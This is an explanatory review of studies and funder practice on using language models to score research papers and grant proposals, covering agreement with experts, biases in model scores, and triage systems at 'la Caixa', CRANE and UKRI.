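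The first use is triage, where a model helps to pick out weak proposals for quick rejection, as the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" already does with human checks. Suppose a funder rejected the fifth of proposals that Gemma 3 ranked lowest. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.26 means the funder would lose about 11% of the proposals in the reviewers' top fifth, compared with 20% under random rejection and about 8% under rejection by a single human reviewer. In the second ESRC call, the funder would avoid reviewing 150 proposals but lose about 16 of the reviewers' top 150. Rejecting only the lowest 5% would lose about 2% of the top fifth but save very little work. A human check before rejection seems essential for all but the smallest cuts.

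*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested two automatic screening methods on 959 proposals to a national programme in India. A screening committee had selected 323 of these for expert review. An unnamed language model rejected 175 of the 323 (54%), while a simple method based on hand-picked keywords rejected 68 (21%). The model rejected more proposals overall, but that does not fully explain the difference, because only 61% of the proposals it let through were ones the committee had chosen, compared with 69% for the keywords.

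The task was to decide whether a proposal fitted the programme's priorities, and the researchers had added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases. The result therefore doesn't show that models are bad at judging quality. It does show why a funder should count the good proposals that a system rejects, since expert reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that the system lets through but won't see one it has excluded.

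The UKRI figures are more encouraging about replacing one reviewer with a model. If each score combines the reviewers' shared judgement with independent errors, the average of two reviewers correlates at about 0.62 with that judgement. Adding Gemma 3's scores, once the funder has put them on the same scale as the reviewers', raises the correlation to 0.66. Adding a third reviewer instead raises it to 0.70. The model therefore provides a little over half the benefit of a third reviewer, at almost no cost.

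The rescaling is important if only some proposals get a model's score. In the second ESRC call, Gemma 3's average score was 0.77 points higher than the reviewers'. If a funder used Gemma 3's raw score whenever it could not find a third reviewer, those proposals' averages would rise by about a quarter of a point, which could change who gets funded.

Sandström and Thelwall also suggest using a model to break ties. Ties matter most near the funding cutoff, among proposals that a panel has already shortlisted, which is where Gemma 3 performed worst. A correlation of 0.17 with the panel's average corresponds to agreeing with the panel on which of two proposals is better about 55% of the time. Neither study tested proposals with tied scores, where the model's advantage over chance could be even smaller. Even a small advantage would be an improvement on drawing lots, provided that the model does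 not consistently favour certain applicants, but there is no evidence that the model would choose better than the panel would after another discussion.

Both studies also suggest using a model to check for biased or unlucky reviews. With a correlation of only 0.26, and with both sets of scores on the same scale, Gemma 3's score would differ from the reviewers' average by at least two standard deviations for about one proposal in ten. In the second ESRC call, that is about 75 proposals. The gap alone cannot show whether the reviewers or the model made the mistake, so it is at best a reason for someone to read the proposal again.

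Comparing the average gap between human and model scores for different groups of applicants would remove much of the random error, but not the model's biases. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), four physicists and two recent models scored 32 one-page proposals without being told who had written them. The physicists gave human-written and AI-written proposals almost the same average, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them 3.59 and 4.47, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave them 3.47 and 4.41. If one group of applicants used AI to write proposals more often than another, a check based on either model could wrongly suggest that the human reviewers were biased against that group.

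## What the scores respond to besides quality

Scores that agree with experts' grades may still depend on things that merely tend to accompany good work, such as a confident abstract, a fashionable topic or an author at a rich university. If so, the scores will be too low for good papers that lack these features.

### Evaluation or guess

Some researchers who developed these scores doubt that ChatGPT evaluates research at all. In *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025) argue that ChatGPT "only guesses at an appropriate score", perhaps by comparing the abstract with the definition of quality and adding some general knowledge.

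The argument in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) starts from the fact that an abstract gives the authors' own account of what they did and found but omits most of the evidence a reader would need to check it. Abstracts may also overstate the findings. The paper cites an analysis of eight journals in which science articles generally made their claims more confidently in the abstract than in the discussion. Yet models usually agree with experts about as well when they have only the abstract as when they have the full text. The full text should help a model that checks the methods. Since it usually doesn't help, models are probably not checking the methods even when they can.

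The conclusion does not strictly follow, because two sets of scores can agree equally well with experts for different reasons. For example, the full text might help a model judge rigour but also distract it with detail. Most of the evidence also comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

Abstracts do contain evidence of quality. They often give the design and the sample size, so a reader can tell a randomised trial with 5,000 patients from a survey of 50 students. Good researchers may also write better abstracts. But a model given only the abstract cannot tell whether a claim is justified.

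Kousha and Thelwall identified 282 three-word phrases that signal a claim to novelty, and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts of 99,245 REF articles. ChatGPT scored these articles 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher on average than the others in each of the REF's four main panels. When GPT-5 mini scored the criteria separately for health and life science articles, the difference was 0.116 for originality, 0.023 for significance and only 0.002 for rigour. The claims themselves may raise the scores, or the articles may really be more original.

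To separate these explanations, Kousha and Thelwall compared each article's rank on ChatGPT's scores with its rank on departmental averages. Articles with the phrases did relatively better on ChatGPT's scores in 33 of the 34 Units of Assessment. But even a perfect model could produce this result, because it would rank an original article near the top, while the departmental average gives every article from a department the same score. A small test they cite is more suggestive. Among 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, those that reviewers considered more novel were more likely to win funding, but GPT-4o did not favour them.

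Another reply is that the scores can be useful even if they don't evaluate quality directly. Nunkoo and Thelwall compare them with citation counts, which involve no reading of the article but can still support expert judgement. This is a reasonable defence of the scores as supporting evidence, but it makes them only as good as their correlation with quality. That correlation may not hold for particular kinds of article, and readers could not tell this from the score. Thelwall and Yaghi consider it "unthinkable" that a serious assessment would rely on a process that did not directly evaluate quality. Authors can also try to influence automated scores, so the correlation may weaken once funding or jobs depend on the scores.

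In the finance study, GPT-4o's scores for correctness predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the model merely repeated authors' claims, since authors advertise originality and importance more than correctness. However, the correctness scores may only have reflected how polished the papers were.

### Retracted papers and supposed errors

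ChatGPT can give high scores to papers whose soundness is in doubt. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, had GPT-4o mini evaluate 217 problematic papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted (formally withdrawn) 173 of them. The others had official expressions of concern or criticism on sites such as PubPeer, where readers discuss published papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. None of GPT-4o mini's 6,510 reports, 30 for each paper, mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got relatively high scores, at or close to 3* or 4*.

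This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem, because peer reviewers had also approved the papers, and some causes of retraction, such as invented data, may not be visible in the text. A stricter test would compare each retracted paper with a sound one on the same topic from the same journal. Still, an expert in the field would probably have heard of a notorious retraction, and a model could have learned of it in training.

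In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models whether each of 161 retracted papers had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, identified 29 as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19. The models often answered that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, and when they did identify one, the reasons they gave were often wrong. A model with web access could look up whether a paper had been retracted.

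In a follow-up test, Thelwall gave the models the full texts of ordinary articles from eight journals and asked whether the methods contained any "clear errors", telling them to leave out anything uncertain. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal. Depending on the journal, GPT-OSS reported them in 58% to 95% of articles, and DeepSeek in 58% to 86% of those for which it gave a usable answer. Thelwall checked the claims for 30 articles. Some were false and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausible serious problems, and both were too complex for him to be sure.

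Such answers are nearly useless for finding flawed papers. If the model reports errors in 99% of sound articles, a report would raise the odds of a real flaw by only about 1%, even if the model also reported errors in every flawed article. Tests with planted flaws are more informative because the researchers know what the model should find. In the test on grant proposals, the model missed most of the planted flaws.

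### Age, length, country and field

Several studies have looked for groups of articles that get unusually high or low scores. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* used 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. The researchers took the same number of articles from each journal in every year to keep the average quality as stable as possible. GPT-4o mini scored each title and abstract once.

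Newer articles scored higher in every field. The correlation between publication year and score averaged 0.18, ranging from 0.08 in mathematics to 0.31 in business. Year explained only 3.6% of the variation in scores on average, but with articles spread evenly over these five publication years, a correlation of 0.18 implies that the average 2023 article scored about half a standard deviation higher than the average 2003 article. Across the seven years that REF 2021 covered, the gap would be only about 0.15 standard deviations.

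GPT-4o mini may be marking down ideas that were new in 2003 but are familiar now, whereas a human assessor can allow for when an article was published. Alternatively, the articles in these journals may have improved. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from these data.

Articles with longer abstracts also scored higher. Length explained 3.3% of the variation in scores on average, and up to 11.7% for some combinations of field and year. The researchers think this is mostly not bias. Some short abstracts belonged to case reports or to summaries for local practitioners, such as an article on dental disease in pet rabbits. The better journals also seemed to allow longer abstracts. In environmental science, the correlation between length and score was 0.45 when the researchers compared journals, but 0.17 among articles in the same journal. But the correlation within journals was positive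 in all five fields they checked, at 0.11 to 0.25, so differences between journals do not fully explain the link.

After allowing for year and length, articles with Canadian first authors scored higher in all 26 fields. Articles from most other large publishing countries also scored higher in most fields, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage, and the UK did not score highest even though the criteria were British. India spends relatively little on research, so its lower scores could reflect scarce resources, bias in the model or both. Year, length and country together explained 12% of the variation in scores within an average field.

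The average scores also differed between fields. They were highest in biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics, and lowest in veterinary science. The researchers recommend dividing each score by the average for its field and year. This would stop veterinary researchers from losing out to neuroscientists because of their field, but it assumes that all fields and years are equally good on average, and it doesn't correct for differences between topics in the same field.

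### Favoured topics

A score gap between two groups of articles is unfair only if it does not match a difference in quality. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, defines bias as a systematic departure from the correct score, which could be the average score that a large group of experts would give. He had no expert scores for the articles he studied, so he looked for other ways to detect bias.

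The study covered 73,489 articles from 15 large health and life science journals. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B each scored every article five times from the abstract and five times from the full text. Thelwall compared the words in the titles and abstracts of articles that scored above and below the median. The table shows the percentage of articles in each group that contain each word, with the groups based on GPT-OSS's scores for abstracts.

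| Word | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genes | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| mice | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The preference for laboratory science over patient studies resembles the pattern in Clinical Medicine. Similar differences appeared within single journals. For example, articles that mentioned patients had significantly lower scores in six of the 15 journals. The preference is therefore not fully explained by stronger journals publishing more laboratory science. But it could still be accurate, since the human assessors in REF 2021 also tended to give lower grades to education and qualitative research.

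Comparing the two models can reveal bias without expert scores. Both scored the same articles with the same instructions, so if one gives a topic relatively higher scores than the other does, at least one of them must be biased. The topics they scored highly were broadly similar, but GPT-OSS gave relatively higher scores to virus research, and Gemma 3 to machine learning and randomised trials.

The virus result may be partly due to how widely each model's scores were spread. Thelwall subtracted one model's raw scores from the other's, and GPT-OSS had the wider spread, with averages for the 15 journals running from 2.21 to 2.69, compared with 2.46 to 2.84 for Gemma 3. Both models gave virus research higher scores, so the gap would look larger for the model with the wider spread even if both ranked every article identically. Other differences do not depend on the spread. The word "gut" was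 140th among the words most associated with high scores from Gemma 3, but was not in the top 1,000 for GPT-OSS. The two models therefore seem to score some topics differently, though perhaps by less than the virus result suggests.

Giving a model the full text instead of only the abstract also changes which articles score well, even if it doesn't bring the scores closer to the experts'. With Gemma 3, articles about patients scored relatively higher when it had only the abstract, and articles about soil scored relatively higher when it had the full text.

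The current version of *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses three models from 2026 to review machine-learning papers that also have human scores. Li and colleagues paired papers on the limitations and risks of AI models, such as audits for bias, with papers that proposed new methods and had the same score from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the papers on limitations 0.475 points lower on a ten-point scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. Because the human scores matched, this is better evidence of bias than a difference in model scores alone, although the human reviewers could have been too generous to the papers on limitations. Li and colleagues suspect that the models' training favours positive responses, which could make the models undervalue papers about failures and harms.

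A model's preference that looks small in one review can matter more if many institutions use the same model. Human reviewers have biases too, but these differ between reviewers and may partly cancel out. If every health faculty used GPT-OSS to compare job applicants, researchers who work with questionnaires would be at a disadvantage in all of them.

### Prestigious universities

Changing only the author's details is a more direct test of bias. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, borrowed the idea from job discrimination studies that send employers similar CVs under different names. They took ten papers published in early 2025 in *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and attributed each to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. GPT-4o mini performed two tasks as an editor and three as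 a reviewer, repeating each 50 times for every combination of paper, name and university.

Papers from the less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer. These differences are at most one point on a scale that ends at 100. But a small penalty matters more when scores are bunched in a narrow band. In the finance study, for example, a 1% penalty would have been about a third of a standard deviation.

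The effect on decisions was less certain. As a reviewer, GPT-4o mini recommended rejecting 7.2% of the papers from the less prestigious universities and 6.7% of the others, a barely significant difference. As an editor, it rejected almost exactly 10% whatever the author's details, which is what would happen if it rejected the same one of the ten papers nearly every time. Quality scores differed by at most 0.3% overall by gender or race. However, women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 1.6 percentage points in recommended rejections.

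Howell and colleagues also emphasise that showing any author details reduced recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. This estimate is less certain than the audit's total of 402,500 responses suggests, because only 500 responses per task were for papers without author details. If rejections were spread evenly over the ten papers, a rate of about 8% in 500 responses would have a margin of error of roughly 2.4 percentage points. The margin would be smaller if rejections were concentrated in one or two papers.

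Ten papers, four universities and one model from 2024 are a narrow basis for general conclusions. A selective journal had accepted all ten papers, and prestige may matter more for borderline work. But Howell and colleagues cite two other audits with similar results, one of more than 1,000 economics papers and one of nine models reviewing machine-learning papers. Human reviewers have a similar bias. In a randomised trial at an economics journal, hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. No people reviewed the ten *PNAS* papers for comparison, so the audit cannot show whether GPT-4o mini is more biased than human reviewers.

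The standard procedure for scoring articles avoids the most direct form of this bias because the model gets only the title and abstract. But the model may still recognise who wrote a paper. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. In another study that Kousha and Thelwall describe, articles with male first authors got slightly more favourable scores relative to departmental averages, even though ChatGPT had no author details. Differences in topic or writing style could explain that result.

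### Papers and reviews written with a model's help

The physicists' test on one-page proposals suggested another bias, in favour of model-written text. Li and colleagues examined it on a larger scale by simulating a conference. They collected 100 papers people had submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same keywords. The three reviewing models scored both sets from 1 to 10, and papers averaging at least 6 counted as accepted.

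| Reviewing model | Average score, human-written | Average score, model-written | Accepted, human-written | Accepted, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The model-written papers gained 0.14 to 0.33 points in score and 9 to 24 percentage points in acceptance rate. Gemini had the smallest difference in scores but the largest in acceptance rate. This can happen when many papers have average scores close to the pass mark, so a small shift moves many of them across it.

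To check whether the model-written papers were simply better, Li and colleagues asked people with graduate-level training in computer science to compare 15 pairs of papers without knowing who had written them. The percentages they report correspond to 17 judgements in favour of the human-written paper, ten in favour of the model-written one and three ties. People therefore did not favour the model-written papers as the models had, but a split of 17 to ten could easily arise by chance. The 15 pairs were also those in which the models had favoured the model-written paper most strongly, so people were more likely to disagree with the models on these pairs than on the others.

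The model-written papers scored higher even though nobody had run the experiments they described, which is more troubling for validity. To save money, Li and colleagues had the writing system predict the results, and capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human-written papers. A human reviewer might not have noticed that the results were predicted either.

Evidence from real conferences is more reassuring. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. The researchers used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as model-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, ratings were higher in model-assisted reviews than in other reviews, by 0.25 points for ordinary papers and 0.63 points for model-assisted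 papers. The extra 0.38 points for model-assisted papers looks like favouritism.

Most of the apparent favouritism towards model-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among the 10,945 papers with both model-assisted and human reviews, the remaining difference was only 0.10 and not quite statistically significant. They found that model-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers in general, which looked like favouritism because model-assisted papers were more often weak. Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that a human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, but 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

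These results are compatible with the simulation. Sharma and colleagues mostly studied papers that people had written with some help, and people wrote or edited the reviews, whereas in the simulation models produced both. The simulated reviews also gave the model-written papers higher scores outright, which general leniency towards weak papers would not explain.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at meta-reviews, in which a senior researcher sums up the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision. By their measure, 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 were model-assisted. Papers with these meta-reviews were more likely to be accepted than others with the same average rating, spread of ratings and subject area. The regression coefficient was 0.214, or about 24% higher odds of acceptance, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%.

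This does not show that the models changed any decisions. Lenient researchers may use models more, or people may let a model summarise the case for an acceptance but write rejections themselves because rejections need more careful reasoning. The detection method could also contribute if praise contains more of the words that models often use than criticism does. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write meta-reviews for 230 papers from the actual reviews, it recommended accepting 44, while the conference had accepted 107. The higher acceptance rate is therefore unlikely to come from people following the model's recommendations.

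### Whose idea of quality

Even a model without these biases would measure quality only as its instructions define it. In most of the studies of published articles, that definition comes from the REF, which rewards contributions to international scholarship. Nunkoo and Thelwall tested instructions that reflect the needs of one country in the Global South, where research may matter more for local industry, health or policy. They chose Mauritius, partly because one of them was designing its national strategy for evaluating research.

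GPT-4o mini scored 1,566 articles with at least one author based in Mauritius. It used three sets of instructions: the REF's usual criteria, the same criteria with significance redefined as benefit to Mauritius, and a new scale that rated only value to Mauritius. The new scale ran from a minor contribution to the country (1*) to an exceptionally valuable one (4*), and the instructions listed important sectors of the economy, such as sugar cane, tourism and renewable energy.

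Redefining significance made little difference to the ranking, perhaps because the definitions of originality and rigour stayed the same. But scores for value to Mauritius had almost no correlation with ordinary quality scores, and in the social sciences the correlation was slightly negative. Random variation cannot explain this, because two methods of obtaining the value scores agreed very closely. The gap between the two kinds of score was much larger in the physical sciences and engineering, where articles averaged 2.68 for quality and 1.86 for value to Mauritius, than in the social sciences, where they averaged 2.64 and 2.59.

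The value scores seem to depend heavily on whether the abstract mentions Mauritius. In each of the three large subject groups, Nunkoo and Thelwall looked at the 50 articles whose value scores were highest relative to their quality scores and the 50 whose value scores were lowest. Between 47 and 50 of the first set named Mauritius, compared with at most one of the second. GPT-4o mini sometimes detected local relevance when the country wasn't named, for example in an article about irrigation software for sugar cane. Nunkoo and Thelwall had no expert ratings to compare with, so they claim only that the scores are plausible, and they don't expect them to be very reliable for individual articles.

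A government's choice between the scores is political. A small country that funds a highly cited article with no local use could be seen as subsidising richer countries. But a biologist who classifies obscure fungi may also teach students and advise the government, and expertise that seems useless now may be needed later. Nunkoo and Thelwall therefore suggest using both kinds of score together.

The choice also affects what counts as a bias. In Mauritius, surveys and interviews were among the kinds of research that scored better for value to the country than for quality, probably because researchers collected the data there. GPT-OSS gave questionnaire studies in the life sciences low scores for quality, but a ministry that wants to know about the health of its own population could reasonably want them to score high.

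## How funders and universities use the scores, and what academics say

Some funders are turning to automated triage because they receive far more applications than they used to. The Research on Research Institute found that 12 funders around the world received an average of 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reported that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants halved. Together, those changes cut an applicant's chance of success to little more than a quarter of what it was.

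AI may not be the main cause of the rise in grant applications. Salmon (2026) points out in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that tighter finances also push researchers and their universities to apply more often.

### Triage at "la Caixa"

The best-documented system belongs to the Spanish foundation "la Caixa". Its CaixaResearch Health programme offers up to €1 million for biomedical projects led from Spain or Portugal, and about one applicant in 20 succeeds. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe how the foundation added automated screening. They work for the foundation or its two suppliers, so this is an insiders' account, though they are frank about mistakes.

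The system uses three small models to sort each proposal into a top, middle or bottom class based on its full text. The models do not generate text as ChatGPT does, although Science|Business called the system generative AI. The foundation trained them on proposals from earlier calls and their peer-review scores, which were on a scale from 1 to 8. In 2023, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54. The models receive no personal information about the applicants.

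If all three models put a proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on the programme's selection committees read it quickly, knowing that the models flagged it. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full peer review with the rest. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only when all three models and both people judge it weak.

| Call | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Put back by the human checkers | Rejected without full review |
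|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | not given | not given | 78 |

The first two rows come from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues. The other rows come from the foundation's results pages, CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2025) and *Results of the Call* (2026), except for the figures 122 and 46, which come from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. In 2026, one more applicant withdrew after the models flagged the proposal.

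The 2022 trial is the most informative because the foundation ran it in secret alongside the normal process. Every proposal still got a full review, so the foundation could see whether the triage would have rejected any that won funding. It would have rejected 86 proposals, one of which won funding. That project was unlike those that usually succeed, and some peer reviewers had thought its impact too local. Rejecting 86 proposals at random would have eliminated four or five that won funding, so the triage did better than chance, although one such error is too few to give a reliable error rate.

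The human checkers made a similar mistake on a proposal that none of the models had flagged. The foundation had mixed in 13 such proposals, and the checkers would have discarded one that later won funding.

The fate of the proposals that people put back is better evidence for the models. About 80 proposals a year reached the interview stage at the time, so about ten of the 65 that people put back in 2022 and 2023 would probably have reached it if they had been typical. Only one did, and it did not win funding. The models were evidently good at picking out proposals that the programme's peer reviewers would not rate highly. Training on the funder's own past scores probably helped, as extra training did in the test on recommendations from biomedical experts.

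Those scores are a limited standard, however. In the 2020 call, shortlisted proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the peer reviewers' ranking and the ranking after interviews. Two unrelated rankings of n items differ by an average of (n² − 1)/(3n) places, which is 3.97 when n is 12. The peer reviewers' ranking of the best proposals therefore barely predicted the final one. Peer reviewers may still be much better at recognising weak proposals, which is all the triage requires.

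### What the foundation can no longer measure

Since 2023, proposals that the triage rejects have not received a full review, so the foundation can't tell how many of them it would have funded. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect later versions of the models to be trained on these proposals as examples of weak work, even though no peer reviewer scored them. If the triage wrongly rejects an unusual project one year, the retrained models may be more likely to flag similar projects the next. Sending a small random sample of the rejected proposals to full review would add little work and would reveal such errors.

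Checking the flagged proposals offsets some of the work that the triage saves. In 2025, each proposal that passed the triage had at least three peer reviewers, so rejecting 76 saved at least 228 reviews. But two people had to check each of the 122 flagged proposals, which took 244 readings. The foundation saves work only because a quick reading takes much less time than a full review.

At a workshop after the 2022 trial, many of the people who had done the checking questioned whether a programme of this size needed the system, and some suggested drawing lots among the proposals that passed an initial screening. The foundation replied that even a small reduction helps its reviewers and that larger programmes could adopt the method. It rejected a lottery because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature and because interviews change the ranking so much.

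The checkers also worried that the models would learn the prejudices of a small group of reviewers who return every year, and that knowing a model had rejected a proposal would make them more likely to reject it too. The foundation accepts that this pressure is real and tells checkers that wrongly rejecting a good proposal is much worse than sending a weak one to review. But it won't hide the models' verdicts, because the checkers would then have to read each proposal as carefully as a full reviewer does. The checkers often overrule the models. They put 26% of flagged proposals back into review in the 2022 trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025.

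Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say the foundation should watch whether the models flag a disproportionate number of proposals led by women. The results pages allow a rough check. In 2025 and 2026 together, the triage removed 77 of the 667 proposals led by women (11.5%) and 75 of the 837 led by men (9.0%), counting the one withdrawal. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. At the next stage, where people did the scoring, 10.8% of the remaining proposals led by women reached an interview, compared with 15.2% of those led by men. Neither gap proves bias, because the proposals may have differed. But the models learn from human scores, so if those scores became biased, the triage could repeat the bias even without applicants' names. Before the trial, the foundation looked for bias by gender and geography in its past selections and found none.

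The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) bars researchers from leading a proposal in 2027 if the one they led in 2026 was rejected by the content check or scored below 5.50 in peer review. Two quick readings can therefore lead to the same ban as a full set of specialist reviews. In 2024, applicants could not contest a rejection once the two checkers had confirmed it, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues called their major point of concern.

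Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) have since announced, in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, that the foundation planned to explain the models' results better, open the algorithm to the public and offer a writing assistant. Public access would let applicants see how the models rate a draft before they submit it, and reword a weak proposal until it passes. The writing assistant could make this rewording easier. Peer reviewers would still catch such a proposal, but the triage would save them less work.

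### The CRANE call

CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network led by Oxford University, used AI much more drastically in 2026. The network has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. In June it invited proposals for short projects, offering grants of up to £50,000 from a total of about £580,000. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before anyone read them, to the dismay of academics. UKRI, which supports the network, was criticised too. By 5 October CRANE had agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

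CRANE (2026) had told applicants in its call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". In the same sentence, it promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. It did not name a tool or mention that AI alone might reject a proposal. Applicants could reasonably have expected AI to help reviewers, and if no reviewer reads a proposal, there is no review for anyone to be accountable for. CRANE also invited research on how to "maintain meaningful human control" when people work with AI.

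The document listed seven criteria for reviewers and the panel:

- fit to the call
- research quality and novelty
- importance of the security problem
- whether the team could deliver the project
- likely outputs and legacy
- value for money
- responsible research

Fit is the most natural criterion to give to a model, although the model in the test with planted flaws missed most cases of poor fit. Judging novelty and importance requires knowing the field, and there is little evidence that models do this well.

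Rejecting half the proposals also requires much more accuracy than rejecting a tenth. If CRANE's tool ranked proposals as well as the best model in Thelwall and colleagues' UKRI study, rejecting the lower half would lose about 35% of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in their top fifth, compared with 50% if proposals were rejected at random. The tool may have been better or worse than that model. But CRANE was a new network, so it had few if any decisions of its own to train or test a tool on. "la Caixa" had several years of scored proposals and ran a trial before it used its tool to reject any.

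In the repeat review, people will assess proposals that AI rejected, which could provide a kind of evidence "la Caixa" no longer collects. For a fair test, the new reviewers must not know which half a proposal came from, and CRANE would have to publish how many of the rejected proposals ranked high enough for funding.

### UKRI's trial and other funders' rules

UKRI itself is moving more cautiously. In September 2026, it announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, starting in October. One is to explore "the safe use of AI-assisted assessment", beginning with a trial on past applications. UKRI and the UK Metascience Unit, a government-backed group that runs experiments on research funding, will compare AI's conclusions with the decisions people made. UKRI says it is making the eight changes because it wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, some of its calls attract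 very large numbers of applications, and generative AI is changing how people write and review proposals. It also promises to keep human judgement central to funding decisions.

A trial on past applications cannot harm any applicant, but it has two weaknesses. Where AI and the panel disagreed, the trial cannot show which was right, partly because most of the rejected projects never took place. Older applications also contain less text written with AI, and in the test on one-page proposals, recent models scored such text more generously than the physicists did. A model could therefore match past decisions well and still favour applicants who use AI today. UKRI could check for this by including recent applications and some proposals that it knows AI wrote.

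Under another of the eight measures, UKRI will test an initial triage by its own staff, who could reject weak applications before peer review. If staff can do this quickly and accurately, AI triage would have to do better than staff, not just save time compared with full review.

The Metascience Unit has also put about £200,000 into a 12-month project to test AI models in four grant-review roles, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. The models would screen out weak proposals, act as a third reviewer, combine reviewers' opinions, or work as a set of specialists that each score one criterion. The team planned to use both funded and unfunded UKRI applications and to finish by October 2026. It also planned to measure how consistent decisions are and how much work the models save reviewers, which correlations alone don't show.

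Stanford Impact Labs, a smaller American funder, has reported encouraging results from its own trial. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that ranked all the applicants in the funder's 2025–2026 round in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. On more than 200 applications, the system was about as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that won funding. However, matching generalists is a lower standard than matching specialists in the topic. The funder's usual shortlisting had also helped decide which proposals could win, so the test could not reveal good proposals that the shortlisting had missed.

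Other funders have restricted AI in assessment. In March 2026 the European Research Council adopted a rule against delegating evaluation to AI. The US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council had already banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals and write reviews. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues attribute these two bans to concerns about factual errors, breaches of confidentiality and bias. An open-weight model would largely solve the confidentiality problem but not the other two. A reviewer who hands over the judgement also still isn't providing the expertise the funder asked for.

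Such rules also allow AI in tasks that don't involve judging quality. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that use automated systems to find suitable reviewers or assign proposals to them. A poor match wastes a reviewer's time, but the proposal still gets a human assessment. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues also cite surveys from 2023 in which researchers saw great potential for AI in repetitive and administrative tasks but thought it should only support human work.

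### Universities and the REF

Universities face a similar choice when they decide which outputs to submit to the REF. Many read and grade their own staff's work first, as the Information School at Sheffield does. Fletcher and colleagues proposed using GPT-4.1 for this in business schools. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook on responsible AI for research funders, includes a case study on using AI to assess journal articles for the UK's block grant. Thelwall co-wrote the handbook, and "la Caixa", the subject of another case study, helps to fund the institute that published it.

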